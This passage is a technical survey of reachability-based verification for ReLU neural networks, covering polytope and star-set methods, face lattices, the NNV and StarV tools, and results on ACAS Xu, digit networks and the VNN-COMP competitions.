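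The Lipschitz constant K is a single rate for the whole input set, while maximum sensitivity is a distance that depends on the centre and radius of the cell. K gives an upper bound on maximum sensitivity, ε(x, δ) ≤ Kδ, but this bound can be much too high for a particular cell.

The three-neuron network with the hidden fault is an extreme case. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.00005, so K is 20,000. For a cell of radius 0.05, the Lipschitz bound allows the output to change by 1,000, but it can never change by more than 1, and in most cells it does not change at all. The difference is smaller for the tanh network in the previous section. Its Lipschitz bound of 7.7δ allows a change of 0.77 in the cell worked by hand, compared with 0.485 from the layer-by-layer calculation.

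### The survey's tests

Liu and colleagues rewrote both methods in Julia and compared them with other verifiers. They aimed for readable code rather than fast code, so the run times depend on their implementations as well as on the methods.

| Test | ExactReach | MaxSens |
|---|---|---|
| Toy network with two hidden layers of two neurons | Requirement holds, 55.8 s | Requirement holds, 2.0 s |
| 150 robustness questions on handwritten-digit networks, limit 2,500 s each | Finished none | Finished quickly but proved few |
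| One ACAS Xu requirement on one network, limit 24 hours | No answer | "Violated", 0.44 s |

On the toy network, ExactReach took 55.8 seconds, while the 13 verifiers that rely on search or optimisation each took less than 0.003 seconds. Most of ExactReach's time was probably software overhead, because four neurons have only 16 combinations of active and inactive states.

The digit networks had two, four or six hidden layers, mostly of 256 neurons, and one input for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image. The methods had to determine whether the network still recognises the digit if every pixel may change by up to 0.02 or 0.05. With 784 inputs, MaxSens can hardly have divided the input set at all, which explains why it proved so few properties.

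The ACAS Xu test required the network to advise "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far away. Liu and colleagues made the test easier by fixing three of the five inputs. Their version of Reluplex confirmed in 2,911 seconds that the requirement holds. MaxSens returned "violated" because their code gives that answer whenever the estimated set extends beyond the permitted outputs. The August 2017 algorithm would have returned UNCERTAIN unless one of its test runs had produced a forbidden output.

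ExactReach timed out because both the preprint's algorithm and the survey's code check every conceivable activation pattern to see whether it is empty. For the 50 neurons of the first layer, that means 2⁵⁰ checks, or about 10¹⁵, so the program could not have finished even that layer in 24 hours. The number of polytopes does not explain the timeout, since with only two inputs varying, Zaslavsky's formula allows the first layer at most 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 non-empty patterns. In the preprint's own experiment, seven neurons per layer required only 128 checks per polytope. A program that finds the non-empty patterns directly would avoid checking the empty ones, but the number of polytopes would still grow from layer to layer.

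### Working with corners instead of inequalities

In *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023) avoided listing every activation pattern by describing each polytope by its corners. Their method applies the layer's linear map to the corners and finds the edges that join them. It adds a point wherever an edge crosses a boundary at which a neuron switches, and adds the origin if the polytope contains it. It then groups all the points by activation pattern and sets their negative coordinates to zero. On the triangle above, the edges cross the axes at (0, 1), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Together with the origin and the original corners, these points give exactly the four parts in the table.

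Zago and colleagues tested the ACAS Xu requirement about a distant and much slower aircraft. They ran each method on all 45 networks for up to 24 hours, using existing Julia versions of the older methods:

| Method | Result on 45 networks |
|---|---|
| Corner-based method | "Holds" on 43, no answer on 2 |
| ExactReach | No answer on any |
| MaxSens | "Violated" on all 45 |
| Reluplex, rerun in Julia | No answer on any |

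The original Reluplex program had proved the same requirement for 41 of the networks, so the Reluplex result in this comparison depended heavily on the software used. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how fast the original Vanderbilt programs would have been.

The corner-based method can also miss corners in three or more dimensions, a problem that the triangle does not show. Dividing a polytope can create a corner in the middle of a face, away from all the original edges, where two neurons switch at once. Suppose a layer with identity weights and zero bias receives a cube whose three coordinates each run from −1 to 1. The part where all neurons are active has a corner at (0, 0, 1), the centre of the top face. The published steps do not find this corner, so the resulting output set leaves out real outputs such as (0.1, 0.1, 1).

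As published, the method can miss outputs, so its 43 answers of "holds" are not proofs. Most of them are still correct, given the 41 earlier proofs by Katz and colleagues.

In one experiment, Zago and colleagues compared the method with a variant that merges all the pieces after each layer into one enclosing polytope. On one ACAS Xu network, the unmerged version reached the third layer with 149 pieces and 2,502 corners in total. The merged version had a single piece with 313,286 corners and ran more slowly. The gap in the published steps makes the exact counts unreliable, but the experiment suggests that using fewer polytopes does not help if each one becomes much more complicated.

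## From polytopes to star sets, 2018 to today

A network that controls a machine runs repeatedly, and each run can multiply the number of polytopes. When Xiang and colleagues applied the exact method to networks in control loops in February 2018, they merged the polytopes after every step. This kept the computation manageable but made the result less precise.

### The polytope method in a control loop

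Their systems follow one of several linear rules at a time:

x(k + 1) = A·x(k) + B·g(x(k))

Here x(k) is the state at step k, g is the network that turns the state into a command, and the matrices A and B depend on the rule in force. Starting from a set of states Xₖ, the algorithm computes the set Gₖ of all commands the network can output, combines the two sets into Xₖ₊₁, and repeats.

To stop the number of polytopes from growing, Xiang and colleagues replaced each set of states with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Every step then starts from a single polytope, but the hull adds points whenever the original set is not convex. In the triangle example of the previous section, it would add the point (1, 1), which the layer cannot output.

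They tested this on a system that alternates between two randomly generated rules, controlled by a random network with four hidden neurons. Both state variables started between −1 and 1, and the unsafe region was a square of side 2 centred at (4, 4). Over five steps the estimated set did not overlap the square, which proved the system safe for that period. Over ten steps it did overlap, so the result was "uncertain", although none of 400 simulated trajectories entered the square.

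Convex hulls add excess, and so does computing the next state from separate sets of states and commands. Suppose a single state variable x lies between −1 and 1, the network outputs the command g(x) = x, and the next state is x − g(x), which is always 0. But the set of possible commands is also [−1, 1], and a program that keeps only the two sets must allow for x = 1 together with a command of −1. It therefore computes [−2, 2] for the next state. The interval doubles at every step, and after ten steps it runs from −1,024 to 1,024.

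Xiang and colleagues write that their algorithm gives "an exact reachable set" if it does not take convex hulls. Their formula for Xₖ₊₁ is exact because it pairs each state with its own command. But the algorithm computes Gₖ without recording which state leads to which command, so a program that follows it has to combine every state with every command, and its result may include points that the system cannot reach. The five-step proof still holds, because extra points can only make a safe system look unsafe. However, the proof requires software that sets inactive neurons to zero, a step that the printed output formula omits, as it did in the December preprint.

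*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes the group's verification software of the same name. In it, the group acknowledges the problem, warning that polytopes can give very loose results in control loops, and addresses it by representing sets differently.

### What a star set is

A star set consists of a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a list of linear inequalities. It contains every point

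x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d

The numbers α₁, …, αₘ weight the basis vectors and are separate from the network's weights. The matrix C and the vector d define the inequalities that the α's must satisfy. Any polytope can take this form, with the centre at the origin, the coordinate directions as basis vectors, and the polytope's own inequalities as the constraints on the α's.

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, brought star sets to neural networks in 2019. A ReLU layer needs two operations, and both are cheap on stars:

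- **Linear map.** Applying Wx + b changes the centre to Wc + b and each basis vector to Wvᵢ. The inequalities stay the same.
- **Cut.** Keeping only the points with h·x ≤ g adds one inequality, (h·v₁)α₁ + … + (h·vₘ)αₘ ≤ g − h·c. The centre and the basis vectors stay the same.

A polytope given by inequalities is just as easy to cut but harder to map. If the map can be reversed, a substitution gives the new inequalities. If the map flattens the polytope, as zeroing a neuron does, the program must eliminate variables. One way is to combine every inequality that bounds a variable from above with every one that bounds it from below, so ten of each can produce 100. Another is to list the corners, map them, and work out the new inequalities from the results. However, the box of possible values for a 28-by-28-pixel image has only 1,568 inequalities but 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

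The triangle with corners (−1, 2), (2, −1) and (−1, −1) shows how a star avoids this work. As a star, it has its centre at (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the inequalities α₁ ≥ −1, α₂ ≥ −1 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. The part where only the first neuron is active also satisfies α₁ ≥ 0 and α₂ ≤ 0. Setting the second coordinate to zero changes the second basis vector to (0, 0), which leaves

x = α₁·(1, 0) + α₂·(0, 0), where α₁ ≥ 0, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 0 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1

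Since α₂ can be as low as −1, α₁ can be as high as 2, and the star is the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The program has to compute the limit of 2 only if a later step needs it, which it does by solving a linear program.

The α's began as the input coordinates, so they also show which inputs produce which outputs. If outputs with a first coordinate of at least 1.5 are unsafe, adding the constraint α₁ ≥ 1.5 leaves a triangle with corners (1.5, −1), (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1). The points in this triangle are exactly the inputs in this part that produce an unsafe output.

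The same record keeps each state paired with its command in a control loop. If the state is x = α and the command is g(x) = α, the next state is α − α = 0.

### The exact ReLU step

To apply ReLU to a layer, the exact algorithm first applies Wx + b to the star and then handles one neuron at a time. For each neuron, it solves two linear programs to find the lowest value l and the highest value u of the neuron's input.

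1. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and the star stays as it is.
2. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive, and the algorithm sets its coordinate to zero in the centre and in every basis vector.
3. If l is negative and u is positive, the algorithm cuts the star in two where the neuron switches. It keeps the active half unchanged and sets the neuron's coordinate to zero in the other.

On the triangle, both neurons' inputs range from −1 to 2, so both neurons can switch between inactive and active. The first neuron splits the triangle into two stars, and the second splits each star again, which gives the four parts found earlier. The original polytope algorithm checked all 2ⁿ activation patterns of a layer with n neurons. The star method splits only on neurons that can switch, and if the program discards empty pieces as they appear, it doesn't have to go through all 2ⁿ patterns.

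In exact analysis, each neuron can still double the number of stars, so a network with N neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ of them. The actual number is usually far smaller. For one ACAS Xu network and the input region of one requirement, Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars, compared with a theoretical limit of 2³⁰⁰.

### The approximate ReLU step

The approximate algorithm never splits a star. When a neuron's input x can be negative or positive, the algorithm introduces a new variable y for the neuron's output and ties it to x with three inequalities:

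y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The method produces a single star with one more variable and three more inequalities, which enclose the bent ReLU line in the smallest possible triangle on a graph of y against x. This star is an over-approximation, so the method is sound but not complete.

The network from the first section, with h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(1 − x) and x between 0 and 2, shows what the ties between variables achieve. The first neuron is always active, so h₁ = x. The input to the second runs from −1 to 1, and the three inequalities become

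h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 1 − x, h₂ ≤ 1 − x/2

The sum h₁ + h₂ is therefore at least 1 and at most 1 + x/2, which cannot exceed 2. The approximate star gives the exact range, [1, 2], whereas separate intervals gave [0, 3]. The star is still too large because it contains h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0.5, although the network gives h₂ = 0 when h₁ = 1. Without the second inequality, the computed range would widen to [0, 2].

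Each new variable makes later linear programs larger, so deep networks remain slow to analyse. But the star grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

### Where the method came from

Stars were first used to verify large linear systems by simulation. In a linear system, the trajectory from any weighted sum of starting points is the same weighted sum of their trajectories. A program can therefore simulate the centre and the basis vectors, then combine those runs to get every other trajectory. Tran and colleagues took their definition of a star from a 2017 paper by Stanley Bak and P. S. Duggirala on such systems.

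The ReLU algorithm for star sets developed from the polytope method. In *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2019), Tran, Musau and colleagues had developed polytope algorithms that run on many processors at once. NNV's polytope algorithm also handles one neuron at a time, and Tran and colleagues call the exact star algorithm "similar to the polyhedron method". Star sets improved on polytopes because mapping and cutting them takes less computation.

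### The tests on ACAS Xu

The 2019 star paper compares six methods on 17 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a safety requirement, and in all 17 the network meets the requirement. Two of the competing methods, DeepZ and DeepPoly, compute over-approximations, and the group reprogrammed both for the comparison. DeepZ uses zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes, and encloses the graph of each ReLU in a parallelogram. DeepPoly starts from a triangle but keeps only one of its two lower inequalities.

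| Method | Processor cores | Cases proved | Average speed compared with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| Polytopes, exact | 90 | 10 | Not given |
| Stars, exact | 90 | 17 | 18.9 times as fast |
| Stars, approximate | 1 | 16 | 118 times as fast |
| DeepPoly | 1 | 6 | 150 times as fast |
| DeepZ | 1 | 5 | 12,734 times as fast |

The comparison with polytopes is the most direct, because both exact methods ran on the same 90 cores. In the ten cases that the polytope method finished within its one-hour limit, the star method was about 50 times faster on average. The paper's figure of "more than 70" also includes the seven time-outs, each counted as one hour.

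The speed advantage over Reluplex depended on the number of cores. In the one case that Tran and colleagues ran with different numbers of cores, the exact star method took 790 seconds on one core, while Reluplex took 653. On ten cores the star method took 80 seconds, because it can process different stars on different cores, while Reluplex could use only one.

The approximate method offered the best balance, completing 16 proofs on a single core, most of them in about six seconds. Tran and colleagues also tested digit-recognition networks, looking for the largest change to every pixel that provably leaves the answer the same. The exact method finished only on the smallest network, which had 140 neurons, and found a limit of 0.0036. The approximate method could prove the answer unchanged only up to 0.0027 on that network, but it also worked on one with 4,000 neurons.

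In the 2020 NNV paper, Tran and colleagues extended the ACAS Xu test to all 45 networks. The exact star method took 1,371 seconds on four cores to determine which networks satisfy one requirement, about 21 times faster than Reluplex. The approximate star method proved the requirement for 29 of the 42 networks that satisfy it. But ReluVal, which refines the cell idea by repeatedly splitting the input set and bounding each part with intervals, needed only 416 seconds on these five-input networks.

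The paper also returned to control loops, testing a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons that had to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front braked. With a linear model of the cars, the system was safe if the car in front started at 29 to 30 metres per second, but unsafe if it started below 27. The controller had been trained with the linear model and worked well on it, but adding a small friction term made every tested case unsafe.

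### Repairing the polytope instead

In 2020, part of the same group showed that polytope computations could also be made fast. In *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, Yang, Tran and colleagues traced the slowness to constant switching between describing polytopes by inequalities and by corners. They store each polytope as a face lattice, a complete list of its corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces that records which face contains which.

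A linear map then changes only the coordinates of the corners. To cut a polytope, the program checks which side of the boundary each corner is on, finds the edges that cross the boundary, and follows the containment records up to the larger faces that cross it. Each crossing edge or larger face produces a new face on the boundary. This method also finds the corners that the 2023 corner-based method misses. For example, cutting a cube where the first neuron switches creates a new edge across the top face, and the second neuron's boundary then crosses that edge at (0, 0, 1).

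Like a star, each piece keeps its link to the inputs, because the program stores the part of the input set it came from and the linear map from that part to the piece. Yang and colleagues settled the requirement mentioned above on all 45 networks in 511 seconds, while NNV's exact stars took 7,457 seconds on the same computer. The NNV paper reported 1,371 seconds, which suggests that a good part of this gap came from the version or settings of NNV. On a requirement with a much larger input region, the face-lattice method finished all 45 networks, while NNV timed out on 31.

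The number of pieces can still double at every neuron. Yang and colleagues also concede that face lattices become complicated in high dimensions, which makes them poorly suited to images.

### Star-based tools today

The 2020 version of NNV handled feedforward and convolutional networks and control systems, according to *NNV 3.0 Summary*, a page by VeriVITAL, the Vanderbilt research group that develops the tool. The 2023 version added recurrent networks and networks that label every pixel of an image. Version 3.0, published in 2026, covers video, three-dimensional medical scans and graph networks, and can check whether changing a sensitive attribute such as gender would alter a prediction. Most of these features use variants of the star in which images or videos replace the basis vectors. NNV still offers polytopes as an option.

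For very large networks, NNV 3.0 also offers a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* gives the example of a street-scene network with 256 × 512 × 19 outputs, about 2.5 million numbers, for which even approximate sets are impractical. NNV 3.0 instead samples inputs from a chosen distribution and computes a set that contains the output with high probability. This guarantee does not extend to every input, which reachable sets were originally meant to cover.

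ModelStar applies stars to a different question: what happens if the network's weights change, for instance through faulty hardware? Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ModelStar*, start with a fixed input x and let the weight matrix vary as W + α₁M₁ + … + αₘMₘ. The layer's output before activation is then

(Wx + b) + α₁M₁x + … + αₘMₘx

which is a star with centre Wx + b and basis vectors Mᵢx. If a later layer varies as well, its α's multiply the earlier ones. The result is no longer linear, and the method has to over-approximate it. In one test, each of the 802,816 weights in the first layer of a digit-recognition network could shift by 0.03 per cent of the layer's weight range. ModelStar proved that the answer stayed correct for 189 of 200 images, compared with 52 for an earlier method.

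Hoang-Dung Tran, now at the University of Florida, develops a separate tool, StarV, with colleagues there and at Toyota. Tran, Choi and colleagues presented it in *StarV* (2025). The tool stores stars in a compressed form that leaves out zeros, which matters for VGG16, an image network with more than 100 million parameters. In the hardest test, 3,000 pixels of one picture could each change by a thousandth of a brightness level. StarV proved in a little over two hours that the network's answer would not change, while NNV ran out of memory and the leading rival, α,β-CROWN, reached the 12-hour limit. The result shows a large memory saving, but the permitted changes were far too small to see.

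StarV can also attach probabilities to a star and compute how likely a violation is. For one ACAS Xu network, the exact method gave a probability of about 9 in a million, but ten million random samples gave 0.4 in a million. The samples contained about 4 violations, while the exact result implies about 90. That gap is too large to be chance, and Tran and colleagues do not explain it.

### Results in competitions

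The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. In 2025 and 2026, the organisers ran all the tools on equally expensive hardware. They awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. Speed did not affect the score as long as the tool finished in time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13. Johnson co-authored both reports.

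| Tool | Main method | Place in 2025 (of 7) | Place in 2026 (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Straight-line bounds and case splitting | 1 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | Logical search combined with bounds | 2 | 4 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes and case splitting | 3 | 3 |
| CORA | Zonotopes and splitting | 4 | 6 |
| NNV | Stars | 5 | 5 |
| nnenum | Stars combined with zonotopes | 6 | 11 |

Vibecheck, a newcomer from Stony Brook University, took second place in 2026, and a second Vanderbilt tool, n2v, came eighth. In 2025, NNV and nnenum would have swapped places under an alternative scoring rule.

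The winner, α,β-CROWN, extends CROWN, the straight-line method mentioned earlier, rather than building a set at every layer. It computes the bounds on a graphics processor and adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten them. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases. NNV's star methods ran only on ordinary processors in 2025, which probably reduced the number of problems it could answer. But PyRAT came third that year without a graphics processor, so hardware does not explain the whole gap.

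Kaulen and colleagues also describe how NNV combines its methods in the competition. NNV first tests sample inputs for a violation. If it finds none, it computes a loose over-approximation, then a tighter one. It uses exact stars only if both fail and the network is small enough.

A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers networks in control loops. In 2025 NNV was one of five tools applied to the competition's 12 benchmark problems, alongside CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The other four took part again in 2026, but NNV did not.
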